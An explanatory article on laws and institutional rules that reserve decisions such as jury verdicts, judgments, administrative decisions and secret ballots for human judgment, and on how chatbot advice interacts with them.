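# Reserving decisions for unassisted human judgment by law or institutional rule

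## What it means to reserve a decision for people

Many laws and institutional rules reserve certain decisions for people, and some also forbid those people to use a machine's help. In an English court, for example, a juror who asks a chatbot about the case breaks the law, but the judge may use one. *The Criminal Procedure Rules* require court staff to ensure that every juror receives written notice that researching the case is an offense. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) permits judges to use generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or code, as a "secondary tool". Judges remain personally responsible for what appears in their names and must read the underlying documents. The guidance advises against using a chatbot for legal research, except as a reminder of material the judge would already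 recognize as correct. Judges who stay within these limits generally do not have to disclose that they used AI.

The verdict and the judgment are both *reserved decisions*, meaning that a law or institutional rule requires a human to make them. The juror also works under an *unassisted-judgment rule*, which bars the decision-maker from using machine or other outside help to reach the decision.

### What advice from a machine looks like

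A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The user types a question or instruction, called a prompt, and the program builds its answer piece by piece. Some products add a web search, but the basic procedure does not involve looking anything up. The output can therefore contain *hallucinations*, incorrect or misleading results such as a citation to a court case that never took place.

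A juror who looks up "negligence" in a dictionary must still apply the definition herself, but she can give a chatbot the facts and ask who should win. *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (National Law Review, 2026) warns defense lawyers that even a juror who asks only for the legal standard of negligence would get a confident, well-structured answer that sounds like a lawyer's and includes citations. The answer might rest on the wrong state's law or on invented cases, and the juror would have no easy way to notice. The article gives no error rates. Models have improved a good deal since October 2025, when the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary cautioned that wrong answers were "not infrequent", but they still present wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

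Advice can also come as a draft, a risk score, a one-word recommendation or a summary of a file, and what it contributes depends on what people ask for and what they do with the reply. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals ruled two to one that the evidence did not support an animal cruelty conviction against a woman who had left her dog in a parked car on a hot day. According to *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the majority and the dissent both used ChatGPT to bolster their arguments.

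### Three kinds of rule, applied to one benefit claim

Suppose a man with a back injury claims a disability benefit, and the agency has a program that reads medical reports and works out whether claimants meet the conditions.

Under an unassisted-judgment rule, an official reads a person's file and decides the case herself. She may consult the statute and a doctor's report, but she may not run a program to assess the case or look at a result that a colleague has already obtained from one.

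A *final-say rule* lets a machine advise but requires a person to make or approve the decision. For example, an official might open a file and find the machine's recommendation, "refuse", at the top with a paragraph of reasons. She can accept or overrule it, and the agency may not send out a refusal until she has decided.

Under *human review on request*, a program decides the claim first, and a claimant it refuses has the right to have an official reconsider the case. No official ever sees the file of a claimant who doesn't ask. If the program refuses 1,000 claims in a month and 60 claimants ask for a review, the other 940 refusals stand without any human having considered them. Strictly speaking, only the review is a reserved decision. The rule also leaves open whether the reviewing official may see the program's reasoning, so people can still dispute whether the review must be unassisted.

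The final-say rule is the hardest of these to define in practice. An official who approves 200 recommendations in a morning without opening a file has formally complied with it. *Automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this a realistic risk. At some point the official's approval no longer counts as meaningful involvement, and the result is a *solely automated decision*, which Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts.

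Spanish administrative lawyers have drawn up a similar scale. Pedraza Córdoba's *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas* distinguishes systems whose output is one of several elements for an official to weigh, systems that recommend an outcome, and systems where a human gets involved only on appeal. Her Spanish examples include non-contributory social security benefits. Her scheme splits the final-say rule in two, which seems useful because an official with one more piece of evidence still has to reach a conclusion, while an official with a recommendation need only agree. At the far end of the scale are decisions made without any such system. These fall under the *reserve of humanity*, the doctrine that public bodies must keep some decisions for humans even when a machine could make them. She treats it as only one of several options for governing decisions that people and machines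 share.

### What "unassisted" leaves in

Everyone who works under an unassisted-judgment rule still has some help. Jurors listen to expert witnesses, the lawyers on both sides, the judge's account of the law and eventually each other. In New South Wales, they may take notes, ask for transcripts and send the judge written questions, according to *The Jury*, a chapter of a Judicial Commission of NSW handbook for trial judges. If expert evidence is unusually complex, the judge may invite them to raise points that need more explanation. They may not make their own inquiries, which rules out internet research, experiments, visits to the scene and questions to anyone except the judge or a fellow juror. Making such inquiries carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison.

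For jurors, the ban on chatbots is part of a broader ban on outside help. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), judges tell jurors not to use online tools or dictionaries, or to contact a family accountant, doctor or lawyer for assistance. Jurors can still get medical knowledge from a doctor who testifies, and who may well be the trial's most important witness, because lawyers can cross-examine that doctor.

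Courts disagree about whether to invite jurors to question witnesses. The Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026), which federal judges use in Pennsylvania and neighboring states, include an option that lets jurors put written questions to witnesses through the judge. Courts in New South Wales have held that inviting such questions compromises the jury's function. The Third Circuit's instructions also forbid jurors to use electronic tools "to help you decide the case", but encourage them to draw on common sense and everyday experience, which must include things they have read.

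What the rules allow also depends on the stage of the decision. California jurors may not discuss the case even with one another until the judge sends them to deliberate. Their job is then to discuss it, but only when all of them are in the room, and after their discharge they may talk to anyone. A voter can spend months reading newspapers, arguing with relatives and questioning a chatbot about the candidates before marking the ballot alone. A student can prepare with a chatbot until the morning of an examination, and some examinations allow a calculator.

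A rule against all machine help would be very hard to follow, because judges already rely on some forms of AI for translation, grammar checking, speech recognition and legal research, as the Canadian Judicial Council notes in a passage that appears in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. A rule can instead define the barred help by its purpose. The Supreme Court of Victoria does not allow its judicial officers to use generative AI for judicial decision-making, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*. A review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, featured in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), found courts using AI on both sides of that line, for administrative and judicial tasks.

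### Whom the rule protects

Reservations also differ in whose interest they serve. Federal judges in the western United States tell jurors this outright. The Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction, explains that the restrictions protect each party's right to a decision based only on evidence presented in court, where witnesses take an oath and the trial process tests their accuracy. That is protection for the people the jury decides about. A secret ballot mainly protects the person deciding. Examination rules exist largely for people who are not in the room, such as the patients of a future surgeon. Details vary by country and institution, but the usual pattern is this:

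| Decision | Who decides | Help that the rule bars | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury verdict | Jurors | Private research, reference works, online tools and the opinions of outsiders, until discharge | The parties to the case |
| Vote by secret ballot | The voter | Company in the voting booth, with exceptions for voters who need help marking the paper | The voter |
| Examination answers | The candidate | Other people, notes, chatbots and any device not on the permitted list, during the examination | The public that relies on the qualification |
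| Court judgment | A judge | Varies: generative AI for decision-making in the Supreme Court of Victoria; no general ban in England and Wales | The parties to the case |
| Automated administrative decision | Software, with an official who approves or reviews | Usually none, since the law restricts the absence of a human being and leaves advice alone | The person decided about |
| Scientific peer review | Expert reviewers | At some journals and funders, giving the manuscript to a chatbot or having one write the review | Authors, and readers who rely on published results |

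Several of these rules protect more than one group. The public has a stake in honest elections, for instance, and honest examinees have a stake in catching those who cheat. But the right response to better machines depends partly on whom a rule mainly protects. A chatbot that gives perfect answers does more damage to an exam than a poor one, because employers then learn less from the grade. A benefit claimant, however, may lose more from a rule that keeps a program's advice away from the official as the program becomes more accurate. Accuracy matters much less in voting, because although a chatbot can get facts about the candidates wrong, there is no correct answer against which to check the choice itself.

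Arguments against automation often conflate the interests of the person making a decision with those of the people it affects. Bhorat's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* defends a qualified right that includes the ability to make our own decisions. Bhorat argues that people who hand over moral and political choices lose the capacity to make them well, which harms the decider. Bhorat also discusses American public agencies that used predictive software in decisions about welfare, homelessness and child protection, where the harm fell on the families concerned. Both complaints may be right, but they call for different rules, because a caseworker who decides every file alone will keep her skills but may still cut off the wrong family's benefits.

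### The main views and what divides them

People who defend or attack reserved decisions mostly take one of six positions. Some value *independence of judgments*, which means that one decision-maker's errors do not tend to coincide with another's. Their model is the jury, because twelve jurors who consult one chatbot may all make its mistake. Others value free choice, as in the secret ballot, where the vote should be the voter's own and nobody should be able to demand or check it. A third group values unaided skill, as tested in examinations, because employers and the public sometimes need to know what a person can do without help. A fourth holds that institutions owe people a human decision-maker even where a machine would do as well, often on the ground of *role-reversibility*, the idea that whoever judges should be someone who could stand in the place of the person judged. Laws against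 solely automated decisions come closest to putting this into practice. Opponents of all these positions make the *better-decision argument*, that institutions owe people the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Supporters of the final-say rule want both the machine's advice and a responsible human being, which is roughly the position the English judiciary has adopted.

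People disagree about these rules on four questions. The first is whether people who decide alone do better or worse than people with machine advice, or than the machine by itself. The second is enforcement, since a court that suspects a juror must, as the National Law Review points out, find out which chatbot the juror used, what it answered and how the answer affected deliberations. The third is whether legislators, judges or the professions whose own work is at stake should set the rules. The fourth is whether any rule will last as machine advice improves, which depends heavily on the reason for the rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary discourages legal research by chatbot because the tools are poor at it, which better models could change. The Ninth Circuit's objection is partly that nobody has tested the juror's private information at trial, which would be true even of a correct answer.

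## Juries and the case for independent judgment

Jurors work under one of the strictest rules in public life requiring unassisted judgment, and its defenders give two main reasons for it. First, the parties to a trial can answer only the evidence they know about, so a verdict that rests on anything else is unfair to them. Second, twelve people who think separately can catch one another's mistakes, which they can't do if they all take their view from the same source. Courts mostly cite fairness. The second argument draws more on mathematics, and better machine advice could eventually defeat it, but not the first.

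### Evidence that both sides can answer

At a trial each side calls witnesses, the other side cross-examines them, and the judge decides what the jury may hear. A juror who looks something up bypasses this process. The Ninth Circuit's *Consideration of Evidence*, an instruction for jurors about to deliberate, warns that such material may be "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Conduct of jurors* (2025) gives a more practical reason for banning experiments and visits to the scene: jurors could hardly reproduce the original conditions.

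Even correct information from a juror can cause problems. Gans (2017), in *The ouija board jurors*, describes the trial in Bristol, England, of a man accused of handling three stolen tires, who said he had bought them recently. One juror, a tire specialist, told the others that a code on the tires meant they were made in the eighth week of 1998, which left very little time for a normal purchase before the date he said he had them. The jury sent the judge a note asking whether it could consider this, and convicted while the judge and the lawyers were still debating a reply. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should have declared a mistrial. Jurors may use expertise to weigh the evidence, but this juror had added to it. The juror may well have read the code correctly, but the defense had no chance to ask a witness how quickly new tires reach the shops.

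A chatbot's answer is harder to rebut than a web page. New Zealand courts can order websites to remove prejudicial articles, but the order has to identify the article, usually by its web address. In *Why AI might pose a risk to a fair trial*, Harvey (2025), a retired district court judge, points out that a chatbot composes its answer when asked, so there is nothing to take down in advance. Harvey adds that the answer may change with the wording of the question. So two jurors who asked about the same defendant could read different accusations, and the defense would see neither.

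### From the ban to the appeal

England made juror research a specific crime in 2015, when Parliament added section 20A to the *Juries Act 1974*. The Law Commission's *Contempt of court* project had recommended the offense two years earlier. A juror commits it by intentionally seeking information that she knows, or ought reasonably to know, is or may be relevant to the case. Seeking information includes asking a question, searching a database, inspecting a place, conducting an experiment and getting someone else to seek the information. Relevant information includes the law, so a juror in a theft trial who asks a chatbot what "dishonestly" means has probably committed the offense, even if the answer is right and she keeps it to herself. Sharing the answer is a separate offense under section 20B.

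The exceptions in section 20A are fairly generous. A juror may ask the judge or fellow jurors questions, look things up for reasons unconnected with the case, and do anything the judge "directs or authorises". The ban runs from the moment the juror takes the oath until the judge discharges her. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and a prosecution can begin only with the Attorney General's consent.

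Even after punishing a juror, a court must decide what should happen to the verdict. The leading American authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Remmer v. United States* (1954). During a tax evasion trial, somebody told a juror that he could profit from a verdict in the defendant's favor. The juror, who later became foreman, reported this to the judge. The judge told the prosecutors but not the defense, and the FBI investigated while the trial was still under way. The judge and prosecutors apparently concluded that the remark was a joke. The defendant learned about it from the newspapers after the jury convicted him.

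The Supreme Court sent the case back for a hearing. It ruled that in a criminal case, courts must presume that any private contact with a juror about the matter on trial has harmed the defendant, unless the contact followed the court's known rules and directions, with the parties' full knowledge. To rebut the presumption, the government must meet a heavy burden at a hearing where the defendant can take part. The justices were also troubled by the investigation itself, because a juror should be able to work without the FBI "or anyone else looking over his shoulder".

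Lower courts disagree about when jurors' exposure to material outside the evidence is harmful enough to undo a verdict. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Hudson, Froehle and Thomas (2026) ask the Supreme Court to settle the question on behalf of their client, Erik Maund, whom a federal jury in Tennessee convicted of conspiracy to commit murder-for-hire. The binders that the jurors took into the jury room contained material that the judge had never admitted as evidence. The judge interviewed the jurors, found that they had considered it and ordered a new trial. In February 2026 the Sixth Circuit reversed that order, reasoning that the remaining evidence was strong enough for the jury to convict anyway. According to the petition, which gives one side's account, the First, Second and Ninth Circuits ask whether the outside material influenced the deliberations, while the Third, Sixth and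 Tenth ask whether it changed the result.

Suppose a juror reads out a chatbot's argument for guilt in a case where the prosecution's evidence was already strong. A court would probably order a new trial if it asks whether the argument influenced the jury, but probably not if it asks whether the argument changed the verdict. The second test spares witnesses from testifying twice. But it is hard to reconcile with the principle that the verdict must rest on the evidence alone, because appeal judges must guess what a different jury would have done.

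### What a court may ask jurors afterwards

Jury secrecy also limits what a court can learn about a chatbot's effect on a verdict. In American federal courts, Rule 606(b) of the rules of evidence bars testimony about what jurors said or did during deliberations, according to the Supreme Court's summary of *Warger v. Shauers*, published by Justia. One exception covers prejudicial information that reached the jury improperly from outside. A juror can therefore testify that a colleague brought in a chatbot's answer, but generally not that the answer changed her own vote. In *Pena-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court added an exception that applies when a juror clearly states that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict.

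English law is stricter. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* makes it an offense to disclose what jurors said or how they voted. In *Regina v. Connor and another* (2004), a majority of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that evidence of deliberations is inadmissible even when it suggests the jury was biased. Lord Steyn dissented but accepted secrecy as the general rule, for reasons he took from Justice Arbour of the Supreme Court of Canada. She argued that jurors who fear exposure will not speak frankly, least of all in favor of an unpopular defendant, and that jurors need protection from reprisals. She found a third reason, the finality of verdicts, unconvincing by itself.

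Here too the courts make an exception for outside influences, and Lord Steyn thought the result absurd. A court could hear evidence that jurors had decided a case by consulting a Ouija board in the jury room, but prosecution counsel felt bound to argue that it could not hear evidence that they had tossed a coin. A chatbot on a juror's phone would presumably count as an outside influence, so a court could hear evidence about it.

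### The Ouija board case

Lord Steyn's example came from the real trial of Stephen Young, who was accused of murdering Harry and Nicola Fuller. In March 1994 the jury in Lewes, in southern England, spent a night in a hotel before reaching a verdict. As Gans tells it, four jurors met in a bedroom after an evening of drinking and improvised a Ouija board, a device meant for receiving messages from the dead, with paper and a glass. They believed they had reached Harry Fuller, who named Young as the killer. One of them told the rest of the jury at breakfast. The jury convicted Young. Its youngest member lost sleep over what had happened and looked for a lawyer, and the fourth one he tried agreed to listen.

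The Court of Appeal decided that it could investigate what happened at the hotel but not what happened in the jury room. According to a summary of *Regina v Young (Stephen)*, it ordered sworn statements from all twelve jurors and the two bailiffs who had looked after them, covering the night in question and nothing later. The judges found a "real danger" that the séance had influenced some jurors and ordered a retrial. The Independent reported that the second jury also convicted Young.

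The judges asked whether the jurors believed the dead man had spoken, or might have let the answers influence them, and declined to rule on whether he really had. They held that one juror may press an opinion on the others as strongly as he likes, but that a revelation that seems to come from outside the jury is different if the jurors treat it as "invested with some external authority however specious". A chatbot's answer easily fits that description. Greater accuracy would not change this, because the test concerns the source's influence over the jurors, and a source that is usually right has more influence than a glass moving across a table.

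Gans objects that the court never explained what else counts as an outside authority. Six years earlier, Utah's Supreme Court had upheld a murder conviction although a juror had prayed for a sign about whether the defense lawyer was telling the truth and told the other jurors she had received one. In 1998 a judge in Newcastle dismissed a juror who wanted the defendant's date of birth to work out his star sign. Gans also doubts that the séance changed anyone's vote. He told the Australian broadcaster SBS, for its news report on jury misconduct, *'Who killed you?'*, that the four jurors were "just letting off steam" during an unpleasant trial. He may be right, but courts can seldom establish what influenced a juror, which is a good reason to keep such sources out.

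### Naming the chatbot

Some courts have added AI to their standard jury instructions. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025), posted for comment in March of that year, extended the ban on outside resources to "artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT". The court received no comments and adopted the wording on October 31, 2025. It applies to civil cases pending or filed on or after December 31, 2025.

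The Third Circuit's model jury instruction for civil trials, by contrast, doesn't mention AI, though it was last updated in March 2026. It names dictionaries, websites and blogs, and covers everything else with the phrase "any other electronic tools". Its examples of smartphones are still Blackberries and iPhones, but in a note the committee tells judges to insert current examples, since technology changes.

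An instruction that names ChatGPT is harder for jurors to misunderstand, and the National Law Review advises defense lawyers to ask for one. A list of what is banned can also mislead, because people tend to assume it is complete. The judge in the Australian trial of Bruce Lehrmann said she had told jurors 17 times not to do their own research, but the trial ended without a verdict after one of them brought research material into the jury room. Gans told SBS that such warnings tend to mention witnesses, the law and the proceedings, whereas this juror had read general material about sexual assault.

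The Third Circuit's ban on tools used "to help you decide" probably matters more than whether an instruction names a brand. Most of these rules target research, but a juror can use a chatbot without doing research in the ordinary sense, for example by typing in her own notes and asking which side has the better argument. She could persuade herself that this didn't violate the Ninth Circuit's instruction, which bans "research, such as consulting dictionaries, searching the Internet, or using other reference materials". An instruction that names chatbots and also bars any tool that helps a juror decide would make it much harder for her to believe she had complied.

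A prospective juror's use of AI can disrupt a trial before a jury is chosen. In June 2026 Judge Dean Bucci was selecting a jury in Georgia for the trial of a woman who had pleaded not guilty to murdering her husband. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that the clerk told him a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answers with others who were waiting. Bucci held that person in contempt, released the whole group and postponed the trial to November. England's section 20A would not have applied because nobody had yet taken the juror's oath. Later that month the National Law Review reported no known case of a court overturning a civil verdict because a juror used AI, although it said such use had probably gone undetected.

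### What separate minds add

The mathematical argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose a group votes by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so learning that one person is wrong says nothing about whether the next one is. *Condorcet's jury theorem* holds that if *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger group does worse, and its accuracy falls toward zero. For an odd number of members *n*, the chance of a correct majority is

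$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the members are right. If three people are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such people, the majority is right 92% of the time.

If all eleven members follow the same adviser, who is right 80% of the time, their votes amount to one vote and the group is also right 80% of the time. This raises each member's accuracy from 70% but lowers the group's from 92%. A conscientious juror who consults a chatbot may therefore improve her own vote while making the verdict less accurate.

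Following the adviser only some of the time helps surprisingly little. Suppose each person follows the adviser with probability one half and otherwise uses her own judgment. When the adviser is right, each person is right 85% of the time and the majority 99.7%. When the adviser is wrong, each person is right only 35% of the time and the majority 15%. Since the adviser is wrong in a fifth of cases, the majority is right about 83% of the time overall.

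| How the eleven decide | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| Each votes on her own judgment | 92% |
| All follow an adviser who is right 80% of the time | 80% |
| Each follows that adviser with probability one half | 83% |
| All vote alone first, and the adviser decides only 6–5 splits | 94% |

The last row shows that the damage comes from letting the adviser replace people's own judgment. If the eleven vote first and turn to the adviser only when they split 6–5, they do slightly better than they would alone, provided that the adviser's mistakes don't tend to coincide with theirs. Once the adviser is right more than about 92% of the time, following it is more accurate than taking eleven independent votes, so accuracy alone no longer justifies relying on independent judgment.

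### Where real juries differ

The 70% is only an illustration, because verdicts can seldom be checked independently and nobody knows how often jurors are right. The theorem also overstates a jury's accuracy by assuming that jurors err independently. Even when isolated from outside influence, twelve people who watch the same witness may all believe the same skillful lie. These shared errors lower the accuracy that an adviser would have to beat.

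Many juries must also be unanimous. Twelve independent jurors who were each right 70% of the time would all vote for the correct answer on the first ballot only about 1.4% of the time. Real juries agree far more often because jurors talk to each other, which by design makes their judgments less independent. Discussion can spread a good argument or a forgotten piece of testimony, but it can just as easily spread one confident juror's mistake. A ban on outside help mainly protects jurors' independence before they deliberate, so that they bring different doubts into the room.

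When a verdict must be unanimous, any one of those doubts can prevent it. In September 2026 a Massachusetts judge declared a mistrial in the case of Lindsay Clancy, charged with murdering her three children, after eleven jurors were ready to clear her of criminal responsibility and one was not. Under majority voting, the eleven would have decided the case. Casey (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*, reports that Clancy's lawyer has since asked for the juror's call and text records from the days of deliberation. As Casey describes it, the motion concerns phone use and doesn't mention a chatbot.

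Defenders of unanimity accept such results because the same rule lets one doubtful juror prevent a wrongful conviction. A shared adviser would weaken that protection even if it improved the average verdict. If all twelve jurors followed the adviser that is right 80% of the time, they would agree in every case, and no juror would object in the one case out of five where they were wrong.

### A court-approved assistant

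Barring jurors from outside sources does not correct their misunderstandings of the judge's instructions. It can leave all twelve with the same error, because they heard the same confusing sentence. If a confusing instruction reduced each juror's accuracy to 40%, a majority vote of eleven jurors would be right only about a quarter of the time. Jacqui Horan, a law professor at Monash University, told SBS that research is instinctive, especially for younger jurors, and that courts should let them ask more questions. Critics of the ban can go further and argue that a court could supply an assistant that holds the judge's instructions and the trial record, and let both sides see every question and answer.

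Existing law could allow this. Section 20A exempts whatever the judge authorizes, and the *Remmer* presumption doesn't apply to contact that the court approves with the parties' full knowledge. In *Who's Allowed in the Jury Room?*, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) describes *United States v. Briscoe*, a recent test of that exception. The trial judge announced in open court that someone would show jurors how to play video evidence, and a technician then entered the jury room to do so. The Tenth Circuit refused to presume any harm. The association also asks whether AI might one day replay evidence for jurors or define a term for them during deliberations.

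The Tenth Circuit contrasted the technician with the court stenographer in *Little v. United States* (1934), who had gone into the jury room to read the instructions aloud. The court in *Little* saw a risk that she would misread them or stress the wrong parts. An assistant that finds a passage of testimony or plays a video resembles the technician. One that explains "reasonable doubt" in its own words has more influence than the stenographer had, and a juror may next ask it whether a broken alibi is enough to convict, which is for the jury to decide.

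The best reply to the critics is that lawyers on both sides can't easily see a jury's exchanges with an assistant without compromising the secrecy of deliberations. A jury's note to the judge is a considered question that the lawyers can discuss before anyone answers. A complete log of a juror's exchanges with an assistant would record half-formed doubts and changes of mind, and jurors who knew that the lawyers were reading it would ask fewer questions, or ask them for the lawyers' benefit. Keeping the log from the lawyers would protect candor, but then nobody could challenge a bad answer in time. The assistant could hold each answer until the lawyers approved it, but it would then mostly be helping the judge write replies.

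An assistant used in every courtroom could also repeat one subtle error in thousands of trials, whereas a judge who explains the law badly misleads one jury at a time. Supporters of these assistants can fairly answer that an error in a recorded system is easier to find and fix than one made in a jury room, which nobody is allowed to ask about.

So far, officials have mostly been interested in using AI to run the jury system and support jurors, rather than to decide cases. Juries Victoria, which runs the jury system in the Australian state of Victoria, is enthusiastic in its *Submission to the VLRC* (2024) about using AI to assess questionnaires, forecast how many jurors a court will need and even predict misconduct. It also considers ways to reduce trauma and improve accessibility for serving jurors. UNC Law's *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025) describes a simulated trial in which language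 models acted as the jurors.

A narrow assistant still seems defensible. It would find testimony and repeat the judge's approved wording, but decline to weigh evidence or apply the law to the facts. If a court wanted the assistant to do more, the 6–5 example suggests that jurors should at least record their own votes before seeing the assistant's assessment.

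## Secret ballots and the case for a free choice

A juror must decide on the evidence, and a court can sometimes set the verdict aside if she didn't. But a voter can choose a candidate for any reason, such as his tax policy, his party or a personal connection, and she doesn't have to justify her choice to anyone. Election law is meant to prevent anyone from forcing or buying that choice, mainly by controlling the minute or so in which she marks her ballot.

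### An official paper, a private booth and no receipt

In British parliamentary elections before 1872, a voter announced his choice aloud to officials while bystanders listened. Clerks wrote it in a poll book, and printers often sold copies. A landlord could look up how his tenants had voted. American voters handed in tickets that the parties printed, often on colored paper, so a party worker who had paid for a vote could watch the right color go into the box.

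The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia replaced open voting with the secret ballot in 1856. The government printed a single paper with every candidate's name, officials handed it out only at the polling station, and the voter marked it alone in a booth. Britain followed with the Ballot Act of 1872, and most American states adopted what they called the Australian ballot within a few years of 1888.

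The secret ballot protects a voter's free choice because she can tell anyone how she voted but can't prove it. Someone who pays her $20 for her vote can't know whether he got it, and an employer who threatens to fire disloyal workers can't tell which ones to fire. This only works if secrecy is compulsory. If voters could choose to take a receipt, the employer would demand to see it, and a worker who had none would look disloyal.

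A vote can be secret from a briber without being secret from everyone. British ballot papers carry a number that officials can match to a voter, so that a court can trace fraudulent votes. Neither the voter nor anyone threatening her can get hold of the record linking her to her ballot.

American states adopted the secret ballot at different times, so researchers can compare them. In *The effect of the secret ballot on voter turnout rates* (1995), Jac Heckelman studied elections for governor between 1870 and 1910 and estimated that the secret ballot cut turnout by about seven percentage points. Heckelman argues that some people had voted only for the money, and nobody would pay them once their votes were secret. Illiteracy may explain part of the drop, since a man who couldn't read could use a colored party ticket much more easily than an official list of names. Bribery also continued. In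 a 1981 study of rural New York, Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser found that parties turned to paying their opponents' supporters to stay at home, which anyone could check.

### Mill's objection

The philosopher John Stuart Mill supported the secret ballot as a young man but argued against it in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). A vote gives the voter power over other people, because everyone must obey the resulting laws. Mill thought nobody has a right to such power for his own benefit, so the voter holds it in trust, and his personal wishes should matter no more than a juror's. Voters should therefore vote "under the eye and criticism of the public". Mill feared that secrecy would teach people to treat the vote as their own property and use it selfishly. He accepted that secrecy was right where threats against voters were a greater danger than selfish voting, but believed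 that in Britain the power of landlords and employers over voters was fading.

The main trouble with public voting is that the landlord who might evict a voter can read the same poll book as the neighbors who might shame him for voting selfishly. Chile kept a form of voting that landowners could monitor until a reform in 1958. In *Land and Power* (2008), Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties had done much better in places where many farm workers depended on a landowner, and that this difference disappeared after the reform, which suggests that monitoring by employers had influenced many Chileans' votes.

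Mill's comparison of voters to jurors also weakens his argument, because jurors deliberate in secret. Members of parliament do vote openly, but they answer to the people who elected them, and ordinary voters have no constituents. Mill was probably right that voters ought to think about more than their own interests, but nobody can make them do so when the ballot is secret.

### Who may help in the booth

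Section 208 of the US Voting Rights Act lets a voter who needs help voting because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write get it from "a person of the voter's choice", other than her employer, her union or an agent of either. Congress evidently worried less about a helper knowing how she voted than about a helper being able to punish her for it.

Britain also lets a disabled voter bring a companion, but has become stricter about everyone else. Parliament was concerned about "family voting", which the House of Commons Library (2023) describes as someone accompanying a voter into or near the booth to influence the vote. The *Ballot Secrecy Act 2023* makes it an offense to be with another person at a polling booth, or near a booth while that person is at it, intending to influence them to vote in a particular way or not to vote. Lawful assistance doesn't count as influence. In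 England and Wales the maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine.

Neither law fits an AI assistant well. Section 208 gives a right to help from a *person*, so a blind voter who would rather have her phone read the ballot aloud must rely on state rules on devices or on the accessible voting machines that federal law requires at polling places. These machines read out the names and mark the one she chooses, without recommending a candidate.

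The British offense also requires a person who is close to the voter. A husband who stands outside the booth and texts instructions to his wife would probably commit it. A company whose chatbot recommends a candidate to her while she votes probably wouldn't, because nobody from the company is with her or near her. Parliament could extend the Act to cover the chatbot, though it isn't obvious that it should. A recommendation on a phone in the booth has much the same effect as advice at breakfast, which no democracy tries to prevent.

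### A phone that keeps a record

The stronger reason to keep an AI assistant out of the booth is that it can keep a record of the vote. Phones already threaten the rule against receipts, because voters can photograph their marked ballot. In *Rideout v. Gardner* (2016), a federal appeals court struck down New Hampshire's ban on sharing such photographs because the state couldn't point to recent vote buying that relied on them. A federal judge in New York upheld a similar ban the following year. Texas goes further and forbids voters to use phones within 100 feet of the voting stations, although they may bring notes on paper, including a list of names they got from a chatbot at home.

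A photograph of a marked ballot is weak proof of how someone voted, because the voter can take it, say she made a mistake and ask for a fresh paper. Image generators weaken it further, since anyone can produce a convincing picture of a ballot. An AI assistant that recorded through camera glasses from the moment she received the paper until it entered the box would provide much stronger proof. Anyone who could open the assistant's history would then have the evidence of her vote that the Australian ballot did away with.

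A voter's conversations with an AI assistant can reveal her likely choice even if she never uses it in the booth. If she has spent a month discussing the candidates with a chatbot, perhaps on an account that her employer provides, her vote is easy to infer from the transcript. The transcript doesn't prove how she voted, because she can still change her mind in the booth, but an employer looking for people to punish may be satisfied with a guess. Postal voters are more exposed, because they mark the ballot at home, where no official can ask anyone to put a phone away or leave the room.

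### Chatbots as election advisers

Election law leaves voters free to choose how they form their opinions, and some already use AI to do so. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the research center AP-NORC conducted in late September 2026. In the poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies how AI persuades people, gave a chatbot an hourlong video of a school board candidates' forum and asked which candidate was the closest match.

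Before the November 2026 midterms, several organizations tested the election information that AI services give voters. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a study of seven AI services done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. The services failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT's guide for one Missouri address included a Senate race that wasn't taking place.

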